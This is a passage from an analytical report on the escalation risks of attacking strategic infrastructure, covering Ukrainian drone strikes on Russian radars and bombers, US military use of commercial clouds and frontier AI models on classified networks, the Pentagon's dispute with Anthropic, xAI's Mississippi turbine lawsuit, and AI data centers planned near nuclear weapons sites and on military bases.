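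If Musk's stated reason influenced his decision at all, Russia got some of what it wanted without firing at a satellite. A company whose network serves millions of civilians has more to lose than the army that rents it, and may withdraw its service while the army still wants to fight. A cloud company with military customers could face the same choice.

### Drone attacks on warning radars, May 2024

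Unlike any of these satellites, the radar station at Armavir in southern Russia had a publicly known role in nuclear command. Its two Voronezh-DM radars have a range of about 6,000 kilometers and scan for ballistic missiles coming from the south. Ukraine's military intelligence service hit the station with a drone on May 22 or 23, 2024. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars. The War Zone, a defense news outlet, said the strike appeared to be the first of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defenses.

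A few days later Ukraine attacked another warning radar, at Orsk, which is near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometers from Ukrainian-held territory. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang 2024) reports that images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south of the country, and another official said they tracked drones and missiles. Acton, whose work on entanglement had described similar attacks, used the curvature of the earth and the height of the Armavir antennas to check what the radar could detect. He found that it could have detected Ukrainian ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector that included Crimea, and drones or aircraft only in unlikely circumstances.

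That gave Ukraine a possible but fairly weak reason to attack Armavir. The United States had recently supplied ballistic missiles with a range of 300 kilometers, which Ukraine had first used in April against an airfield in Crimea. If Ukraine wanted to stop the radar from detecting such missiles, the attack was close to being incidental in Acton's sense. The explanation doesn't work for Orsk, where the radar faces Kazakhstan and covers the Middle East and western China. Acton found it even less plausible that this radar helped Russia shoot down Ukrainian weapons.

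An American official told *The Washington Post* that the radars had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine and that damaging them could harm strategic stability between Russia and the United States. Washington formally raised its concerns with Kyiv but did not reduce its support as a result. Soon afterwards, the Biden administration allowed Ukraine to fire American weapons at Russian units attacking from across the border.

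Russia's public response was restrained. Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, was the first official figure to acknowledge the attacks, and he speculated that the United States might have known about them or even directed them. On June 3 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of irresponsibly failing to stop Ukraine. Russia made no publicly known change to the alert level of its nuclear forces.

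Russia still had most of its warning system. The damage to one radar at Armavir left a gap to the south, but American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic, which other Russian radars cover. Russia's warning satellites were also still in orbit. Losing one southern radar was far from enough to stop Russia's nuclear forces from responding, which was the condition its 2020 doctrine set for using nuclear weapons after such an attack.

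### Drone attacks on bombers, June 2025

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases, including Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the Arctic, with drones it had smuggled into Russia. Zelensky said the operation, which Ukraine called Spider's Web, had used 117 drones.

Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Two American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 had been hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. Ryabkov said the aircraft had been damaged and that Russia would repair them, which is hard to believe because videos and satellite images showed wrecked bombers.

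The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which are part of Russia's strategic nuclear forces and can carry nuclear cruise missiles. They also included Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons too. Russia stopped building both types in the early 1990s and cannot easily replace them. But it had also been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine therefore had a much clearer military reason to attack the bombers than the radars, and Russian leaders could explain the attack without assuming it was aimed at their nuclear forces.

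The White House said that Ukraine had not told President Trump about the operation in advance. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of an opponent's nuclear forces raised the risk of escalation because nobody could be sure how the other side would react. Trump spoke to Putin on June 4 and said Putin had told him "very strongly" that Russia would have to respond.

Two nights later Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian air force. Russia's defense ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". The attack was heavy but not unusual for Russia, which had launched 472 drones the night before Ukraine attacked the bases. If this was the response Putin had promised, it was similar to the attacks Russia was already carrying out.

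### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so a Russian officer who saw a radar damaged or bombers burning after a drone attack had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. The mistake that Acton calls misinterpreted warning therefore could not easily arise between the two countries.

The United States could have launched such missiles, and Rogozin suspected that it was involved. Because the United States had not carried out the attacks itself, American officials could reassure Moscow by saying publicly that they had complained to Kyiv about the radars, or that Trump had not known about the plan to hit the bombers. A state that had just bombed a rival's AI campus could not reassure the rival by denying responsibility in this way.

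The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Under a broad reading, Ukraine's June 2025 operation could have qualified, given how much help the country received from the United States. Russia still did not use nuclear weapons, which suggests that its leaders were more cautious than their published policy required.

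The war had also given both sides time to learn. Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with drones as early as December 2022, when Russia's defense ministry reported slight damage to two aircraft. By the time Ukraine hit a large number of bombers, Russian commanders had seen many smaller attacks and knew that they had not led to an attack on the rest of the nuclear forces. Russia was also already fighting Ukraine with most of its conventional weapons, so it could retaliate without starting a new war. Leaders in peacetime would have no such experience if missiles hit a data center on their territory.

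The attacks count against the claim that any damage to a nuclear power's warning system is likely to cause nuclear use. Kroenig and Massa could reasonably add the bombers to their historical cases. The Armavir attack is more valuable evidence, because it fills a gap in those cases. But a few attacks cannot rule out a small risk. If each of the three operations had carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 94% chance that none led to it. The risk could be considerably higher when the attacker has nuclear weapons and destroys so much of the warning system that the victim can no longer see whether nuclear weapons are coming.

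## 2013 to 2026: commercial clouds and frontier models enter classified work

The American government began to entrust secret computing to commercial providers in 2013, when the CIA gave Amazon a ten-year contract, worth up to $600 million, to build a cloud for the US intelligence agencies. The cloud opened in 2014 and ran much the same software as Amazon's public cloud, but on separate machines behind the agencies' own firewalls. An analyst who needed extra processing power could rent it for an afternoon instead of waiting for the agency to buy and install servers.

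The armed forces took longer. In 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, and in 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract and dropped its plan to use a single supplier. In December 2022 it awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total, at every classification level up to top secret. The CIA had already moved from one supplier to several in 2020, when it signed up those four companies and IBM.

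Under these contracts, the same company routinely runs both American military and commercial work. Whether the two also share buildings or chips depends on the kind of cloud region the military customer uses.

### How a secret region differs from a public one

The Pentagon sorts its data into Impact Levels, and security officials must approve a cloud region before it can hold data at a given level. IL5 is the highest level for unclassified data, IL6 covers classified data, and IL7 covers top-secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) specifies that IL6 covers data up to the secret level.

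| Cloud region | Military data it may hold | What keeps it apart | Closest likely sharing with commercial work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public or low-sensitivity data | Software only | The same chips |
| Government | Sensitive unclassified data (IL4 and IL5) | Separate data centers in the United States for agencies, contractors and other approved customers | The same site, and at IL4 the same chips |
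| Secret | Classified data up to secret (IL6) | Its own machines and classified network, with cleared staff | The same operator, possibly the same site |
| Top secret | Top-secret data (IL7) | Its own machines and a further separate network | The same operator, possibly the same site |

Government cloud regions mix military work with other customers' work the most. At IL5, the Pentagon wants its work physically separate from non-federal customers' work, but a cloud company can do this by reserving particular machines for military use. Machines serving a defense contractor may be in the same building, so a fire could stop both the military's work and the contractor's.

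Outsiders can say only that the classified regions are possibly on the same sites as commercial data centers, because the companies don't publish the addresses. Amazon advertises physical isolation for its top-secret cloud, which rules out shared machines, but a foreign planner can't tell from this how far away the nearest commercial building is.

Some of these regions may soon be as large as the campuses that train frontier models. In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for its government, secret and top-secret regions, with construction starting in 2026. That is more power than the New Carlisle campus has for its computing hardware, although Amazon will divide it among several regions. Foreign analysts who estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment might struggle to tell the new government data centers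 from commercial training sites.

### Where the data may be kept

US rules require cloud companies to store Pentagon data within the United States unless it is on Defense Department premises or the responsible official approves another location, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The rule applies only to Pentagon data, so Amazon can store military files in Virginia and host a food-delivery app in Dubai.

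An attacker may not distinguish data centers that hold military work from those that don't. After drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026, an Amazon spokesperson did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether any of them held American military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* that Amazon keeps all classified, IL4 and IL5 work in the United States. He added that the damaged sites could still have held contractors' data or non-operational data.

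Commanders also have a reason to want AI models run closer to the fighting, since a delay of a few tenths of a second can matter to someone tracking a drone. Just Security therefore thinks that if the US military used commercial sites in the Gulf, it was more likely running AI models there than storing files. It found no public evidence of either.

Other countries' militaries have stored secret data abroad. Israel's signals intelligence unit reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft data centers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in autumn 2025. An attack on those data centers would have hit a NATO country and European businesses' data as well as the Israeli files.

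The American rule keeps most military data out of range of a regional enemy's drones, but a major power would have to attack the American homeland to destroy the computers holding it. US leaders would probably react far more strongly to that than to the loss of a rented data hall in Bahrain.

### Which models run on classified networks

OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably the first frontier model on a top-secret network. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed the model for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. That November, Anthropic, Amazon and the defense software company Palantir announced that intelligence and defense agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models through Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud at the secret level. The Pentagon has used Claude for military purposes since 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate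 Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (the maker of Grok, now part of SpaceX). When the department launched a general AI platform that December, Anthropic's Claude was still the only one of the four companies' models in its classified work, DefenseScoop reported. Military staff used Claude in systems including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps them find and select targets.

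The Pentagon expanded its pool of AI suppliers on May 1, 2026, when it announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection to deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. Oracle joined the list later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department was already using OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools in military settings and that the new agreements extended them to everyday operations. DefenseScoop could not determine which of the eight companies already had full authorization for classified networks.

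The list includes companies that make models and companies that mainly supply the machines. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Google can do both, as it has offered Gemini since 2025 on sealed racks of servers that a customer keeps in its own building. It is less clear whose machines run Grok on the top-secret network.

The tasks are only partly public. The Pentagon's announcement listed combining data, understanding a situation and helping people make decisions, which could cover almost any intelligence work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected much of the benefit to come from paperwork, such as filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points.

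### GenAI.mil

Most military users access these models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025, with Google's Gemini, for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It had over 1.3 million users by May 2026 and almost 1.7 million by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

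The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini, on August 31. All three models are cleared there for IL5, so they can handle sensitive data but nothing classified. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the military version of ChatGPT would help with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can use it to fill out travel forms, for example.

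Opinions of GenAI.mil vary. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. Another, who paid for Claude at home, said they could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let them build agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's statement in May that users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. A week-long failure of the platform would delay a lot of paperwork but would not stop commanders from fighting a war.

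### How a model gets onto a closed network

A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so it fits on a portable drive. Cleared staff can carry the encrypted files into a secure building or send them through a device that lets data pass only inward. Staff inside scan the files for malicious code and check them against the developer's digital fingerprint to make sure nothing has changed. They then load the weights onto servers with AI chips and test the model before security officials approve it for use.

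Once installed, the copy needs no connection to the developer. Microsoft described the GPT-4 it installed in 2024 as static, meaning the model could read an analyst's files but did not learn from them. Without a connection, the developer can't see what people ask the model, and it can't correct a fault until somebody brings in a new version.

The classified copy would keep working if an attacker destroyed the site where it was trained, and its users might first learn of the attack from the news. The loss would affect them later, when no new version arrived to fix a known weakness. The developer might also reassign engineers who supported the copy to help rebuild the company.

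Some military users could lose service immediately if a training campus went offline. The campus may also run finished models for the public, so a contractor using the ordinary commercial version for unclassified work would be cut off along with everyone else. The cloud company could move that work to another region if it had spare chips. Work on a closed network would be harder to move, because in a crisis the network can use only the chips already on it.

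An attack on the building where the classified copy runs would endanger it much more. The Pentagon can install copies in several places, so a foreign government would have to find all of them to turn the model off.

### Six months to remove Claude

A dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gave a rough indication of how much the Pentagon depended on the company's model, Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their products, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude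 Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon was to keep using Claude for six months after the defense secretary called Claude a security risk, evidently because officials did not think they could switch it off at once. The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, and Just Security cites reports that Anthropic's software stayed in use during the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury.

The 180 days ran out on September 2. On September 10 Michael said about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Court rulings may have complicated the timetable, since the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law and a California judge suspended that designation in March. The work closest to combat seems to have moved first. Michael said that everything on Maven and Palantir's other systems had switched "months ago", and that some Maven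 users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He said that if a supplier's model fell behind the frontier, troops would be left with inferior software. Destroying a developer's training site would have a similar effect on the Pentagon. The department's model would still work but would slowly become out of date, and the department could replace it with a competitor's within months.

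The courts treated AI as something the armed forces could not easily do without. In April a federal appeals panel in Washington refused to suspend the designation, saying the case concerned how the department secured "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reported. On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its information systems was a national-security risk. A California court had ruled against the parallel designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

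The episode therefore suggests that the Pentagon depends strongly on frontier models in general, but less strongly and only temporarily on any particular one. An attacker would have to set back several American developers at once to have much effect on the models available to it.

### The Mississippi lawsuit

The most detailed public claims about military use of a commercial AI site come from a dispute over air pollution. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its data centers. The NAACP alleged that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines without permits and that together they could generate at least 495 megawatts. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company in 2025 that it didn't need permits because the turbines were mobile and temporary.

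On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to let the government join the case and then dismiss it. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the department argued that the lawsuit threatened national security because it sought to shut off power for AI that supported military operations. The department attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley said Grok was one of only three proprietary models suitable for critical operations across secret and top-secret networks.

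Stanley also gave an example from the Iran war, saying that the government version of Grok, through Maven, had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) points out that the declaration did not explain how operators had used Grok. It might have ranked possible targets or summarized intelligence reports about targets that officers had already chosen. Stanley said more generally that Maven used Grok for targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment.

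The claim is hard to reconcile with Michael's remark that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which was Claude. The first 96 hours of the war ended at about the time Hegseth made the determination against Anthropic. Both models may have been running on Maven by then, and Michael may have been exaggerating or thinking of an earlier period. Stanley may also have credited Grok with work it did alongside other software, in a document meant to keep Grok's power on.

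Reports about Claude's role in the war are also hard to check. In March, an apparent American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, and some observers suspected that Claude had helped select the target. Crootof (2026) noted in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that this was speculation and blamed the Pentagon's process for choosing targets.

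xAI went further than the government. In October it told a federal appeals court that the armed forces were relying on Grok for targeting "in an ongoing military conflict". If the judge ordered the turbines off, the company said, Grok "would effectively cease to function". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the Southaven facilities support Claude and Gemini. Anyone who attacked the site to stop Grok would therefore disrupt two of xAI's competitors, including the one that the Pentagon had just excluded.

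Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the NAACP, said in a statement that the case "isn't about national security" and that the government was trying to protect wealthy technology companies from pollution laws, the Mississippi Free Press reported.

The government has failed to stop the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the lawsuit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). Four days later, the Justice Department filed a new complaint, again citing the military's use of Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On October 30, Brown also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*,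 2026).

### What the armed forces would lose at Southaven

xAI's statement that Grok would stop working is probably true of the public service. It is much less likely to be true of a copy on a top-secret network, unless that copy runs on machines that depend on the same turbines. Stanley's argument was mostly about the future. Without the power plant, Stanley said, xAI would lose capacity to train new versions, and the Pentagon would then find it harder to keep pace with adversaries. The declaration also mentioned limits on reserve computing, which could matter if military demand suddenly rose.

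Stanley's figures suggest that the classified work itself needs little computing power. Terrill reports that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day on the top-secret network, or about 23,000 a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2025 that one of its eight-chip servers could read about 73,700 tokens a second or write about 14,800.

Grok may need several times as much computing per token, and the network must have enough capacity for busy hours. But even 50 such servers would use about half a megawatt, roughly a thousandth of what the NAACP said the turbines could generate. The Pentagon could run that many servers in an ordinary room on a military base. So the site is probably most useful to the military for training the next Grok, as Stanley argued, and Maven's current top-secret work can require very little of its capacity.

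The court filings name the Southaven site, identify its power supply and connect it to 2,000 targets in a recent war. A foreign planner who reads them might wrongly conclude that bombing the site would cripple American targeting.

The Justice Department did not need to publish any of this to make its legal argument. Its lawyers told the judge that the government could end a private lawsuit of this kind because enforcing federal law was the president's responsibility, and that its reasons for doing so did not determine whether the court should dismiss the case. The security claims may have been meant to persuade the public or a higher court, but rivals can also read them.

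They would also make it harder for American leaders to play down an attack. When Russia threatened commercial satellites in 2022, the White House called them American infrastructure but said little about what they did for the armed forces. At Southaven, the government itself has described the military use and said national security depends on it. If another country bombed the site to delay xAI's next model, officials in Washington could reasonably see it as an attack on the forces that had just used Grok in a war, even though none of the uses Stanley listed involves missile warning or nuclear command.

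## 2024 to 2026: AI computing at nuclear weapons laboratories and on military land

The laboratories and factories that design, build and maintain American nuclear warheads also use AI, and since 2025 the government has been inviting companies to put data centers on land next to some of them. This complex belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency within the Department of Energy. It has no role in detecting missiles or ordering launches, but most people would call it nuclear, and a president just told that missiles had hit it might do the same.

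### Why weapons laboratories need supercomputers

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Since then it has relied on stockpile stewardship, a program of inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulations that checks whether aging warheads would still work. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs most of the other parts, such as fuzes and safety devices. Every year the directors of the three laboratories report on the condition of the weapons and whether the country needs to resume testing.

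Warheads change as they age. Plutonium gives off helium as it decays, and the plastics and high explosives around it slowly deteriorate. To find out whether a small change matters, physicists simulate the detonation. They divide the warhead into a vast number of cells and calculate the pressure, temperature and radiation in each one every tiny fraction of a second. They have to repeat the simulation with slightly different values because nobody knows exactly how plutonium behaves under such conditions.

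AI can shorten this work. A neural network trained on thousands of finished simulations can estimate the result of another one almost immediately, so scientists can run the full calculation only for cases that look interesting. Livermore used this method before its successful fusion experiment in December 2022 and estimated a 74% chance of ignition. The method is harder to trust for warheads because the laboratories can't detonate one to check an estimate.

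### Which machines run AI

The Energy Department's main machines for this work at Los Alamos and Livermore can run both simulations and AI models.

| Machine | Network | Scale | Stated uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | Classified | 44,544 AMD processors, about 30 megawatts | Weapons simulations for all three laboratories, increasingly combined with AI |
| Tuolumne, Livermore | Unclassified | About a tenth of El Capitan | Open research, including fusion and biology |
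| Venado, Los Alamos | Opened in 2024 for open research; classified under a 2025 plan | 2,560 Nvidia processors that combine an AI chip with a conventional one | Materials and energy research, and running OpenAI's models |
| Mission, Los Alamos | Classified | Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips; due in 2027 | Weapons simulations and AI |
| Vision, Los Alamos | Unclassified | Also Vera Rubin chips | Open research with AI |

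El Capitan was the world's fastest supercomputer when it entered the rankings in November 2024, but the New Carlisle campus, a frontier training site, has about 35 times as much power for its computing hardware. A rival that wanted to delay the next frontier model would gain very little by destroying El Capitan.

OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, with Microsoft's help, for scientists at all three laboratories. It listed uses such as treating disease and protecting the power grid from hackers. It also mentioned work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials, and said its researchers with security clearances would review such uses. Los Alamos and OpenAI share a model under this arrangement, but not chips or a site.

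None of these computers takes part in commanding nuclear forces. If a missile destroyed El Capitan, a submarine crew could still receive a launch order and carry it out with warheads that the laboratories had assessed long before. Over the following months or years, the weapons designers would fall behind on assessments and new designs. The attack might also kill many people who work at Livermore, and the president would have to respond to those deaths regardless of what happened to the computer.

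### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order required the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in one platform, where researchers could train AI models and use AI agents to plan experiments. The department owns the platform and has divided its work into energy, basic science and national security, which includes keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

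The platform covers both open and classified research, but the two can run on separate machines. A biologist can run an unclassified model on Tuolumne while a weapons designer works on El Capitan, and both projects count as part of the Genesis Mission. Foreign analysts may not distinguish between them as carefully, because the program's own description mentions chatbot companies and nuclear warheads together.

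The sharing of chips between government and companies has gone furthest at laboratories that don't design weapons. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the department is hosting two AI supercomputers, Lux and Discovery. AMD and its partners are helping to pay for them and will share the computing time with the government. At Argonne, near Chicago, Nvidia and Oracle are working with the department on Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, almost 40 times as many AI chips as Venado has. These machines are for open science, so an attack on them would interrupt commercial and government research but not secret weapons work.

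### Private data centers on Energy Department land

The Energy Department also wants companies to build their own data centers on its land. It listed 16 possible sites in April 2025. In July it chose four to go first: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

Savannah River has the closest connection to nuclear weapons. Its five reactors helped produce about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). In July 2026 the NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center. The project would have two gigawatts of its own generating capacity, at first from natural gas and later from nuclear reactors.

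The Savannah River Site still processes tritium, a gas that boosts the explosive power of warheads and needs regular replacement because it decays. The NNSA is also building a plant there to make plutonium cores for new warheads. The main building alone has a cost baseline of $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). However, the site covers 310 square miles, slightly more than New York City, so the data center could be many miles from the plutonium.

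The main nuclear activity at Paducah today is cleanup. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes the location as a Cold War-era enrichment site. The investment company Brookfield plans a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and NextEra Energy would supply it from two gigawatts of new gas-fired generation and a large set of batteries. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the Department of Energy puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031. When the department announced the project in July 2026, the power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator.

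The department had offered two parcels at Oak Ridge for data centers, one near the national laboratory and one including part of the old K-25 complex, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. The reservation also contains the Y-12 plant, which makes uranium parts for today's warheads. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was turning down the proposals for now to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth in Ohio. A spokesman said it had not ruled out a data center at Oak Ridge later. He gave no other reason for the change, so there is no sign that the department wanted to keep data centers away from Y-12.

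Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant, was not one of the four sites chosen in 2025 but has overtaken some of them. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a campus on a federally owned site in Ohio, presumably Portsmouth. The lease would put one of OpenAI's main sites on land where the government once enriched uranium for bombs.

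Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge and Savannah River sought proposals in the autumn of 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The Idaho laboratory studies reactors and does not design weapons, although the Navy examines used fuel from its submarines and aircraft carriers there. The laboratory said in its announcement, which the Department of Energy distributed, that its site covers 890 square miles.

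### Why officials want data centers there

These places have a lot of empty land and, in many cases, the power lines that once served enormous factories. Paducah also has water, fiber-optic cables and spare transmission capacity. According to Converge Digest, security was another reason the department chose the four sites. Building there also saves time because the government already owns the land. In April 2026, President Trump formally found that the limits of the electric grid were a growing threat to national defense (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*).

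Officials also hope that using federal land will help them overcome local opposition, according to a news report quoted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). In an August 2026 poll, roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. New York's governor has stopped new very large data centers for a year, and the two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums, though these don't apply within the city.

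The security argument is only partly convincing. Guards and fences help against saboteurs and against thieves who want to copy a model's weights, but not against ballistic missiles. Federal land may offer an advantage against drones, a more recent worry, because the armed forces and the Energy Department have legal authority to bring drones down over some of their most sensitive sites, which private companies generally lack. But it isn't clear that this authority would cover a commercial tenant's buildings.

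### The campus next to Pantex

The Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, is the only place where the United States assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons. Next to it, Fermi America, a startup co-founded by former Energy Secretary Rick Perry, is developing a private campus for AI data centers. The company plans 11 gigawatts of power, more than ten times what New Carlisle has for its computing hardware. Fermi would supply buildings and electricity, and tenants would bring the chips. In December 2025, a prospective first tenant pulled out of an agreement to help finance construction. Later that month, *Trump, atoms, AI and the Texas data center gusher* (Plautz, 2025) described crews moving earth on 5,800 acres just outside the plant's barbed-wire fence.

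The campus and the Pantex plant occupy separate sites, but both have leased land from Texas Tech University. Fermi's lease runs for 99 years. NEI Magazine says that Pantex has used about 6,000 acres of the university's land as a buffer zone for safety and security. The campus is similar in size, so much of it may stand on the former buffer. Fermi also exchanged a piece of land with the federal government in a deal that involved almost 30 agencies and took 45 days.

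Fermi told nuclear regulators that being next to Pantex was an advantage, because earlier environmental reviews of the area would speed up permits. It also called the plant "federally hardened". The heavily protected buildings at Pantex protect the weapons inside them but do not protect a server hall outside the plant.

The clearest physical link between Fermi and Pantex is a new water main. In March 2026 the NNSA approved an easement for the main, which Fermi will own, to cross about 15,000 feet (4.6 kilometers) of Pantex land. The NNSA's *Fermi America Secondary Water Main Project* says the pipe will have hydrants every half mile for maintenance and emergencies, and that the contractor running Pantex will oversee the work. Fermi's crews will therefore need access to government land to repair the pipe, and Pantex could in principle use the hydrants to fight a fire.

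The two sites do not seem to share electricity. Fermi is building its own supply, starting with gas, and Pantex needs very little by comparison. Five wind turbines on Pantex land, totaling 11.5 megawatts, can cover more than half of the plant's annual electricity use. There is no public evidence that Pantex will run work on the tenants' chips. Each site has its own guards, although Fermi's representative has described the security buffers around Pantex as a benefit to the campus.

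If a rival fired conventional missiles at the finished campus to stop a training run, the tenants would lose their chips and Pantex would probably halt work for a while. The attack would not affect any warheads already on missiles or in storage bunkers at bomber bases, or the warning radars and communications, so by that measure it would do almost nothing to American nuclear forces.

An attack on the computer may not look like one in the first few minutes, when officials know only that missiles are landing beside the plant through which every American warhead passes. They would have good reason to doubt that the attacker meant to disarm the United States, since an enemy trying to do that would strike submarines, missile silos and command centers before a warhead plant. But a missile that missed the campus by a few miles could hit buildings that hold plutonium and high explosives. If that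 spread radioactive material toward Amarillo, the attacker's explanation that it had aimed at a computer would matter little.

### Data centers on military bases

In October 2025, the Air Force offered data center developers leases of up to 50 years on about 3,100 acres at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and Robins in Georgia. None of them is a base for nuclear bombers or land-based missiles, but Edwards tests the new B-21 bomber, which will carry nuclear weapons. An attack on a data center there could look like an attempt to destroy the bombers before they entered service.

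By contrast, the Army's main goal has been electricity. In June 2026 it asked companies to build power plants at seven installations (Jamison, 2026, *Army Issues RFP for Commercial Power Generation Under Strategic Capital Initiative*). Data centers were already part of its plans by then, and an earlier call for ideas had brought in 200 proposals (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*).

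On November 19 the Army issued a larger request, covering land at nine bases in nine states. *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (J News Network, 2026) describes it as a formal call for proposals. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists the bases as Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Pine Bluff Arsenal and the Blue Grass, Sierra and Tooele depots. The leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and companies have until January 18, 2027, to apply.

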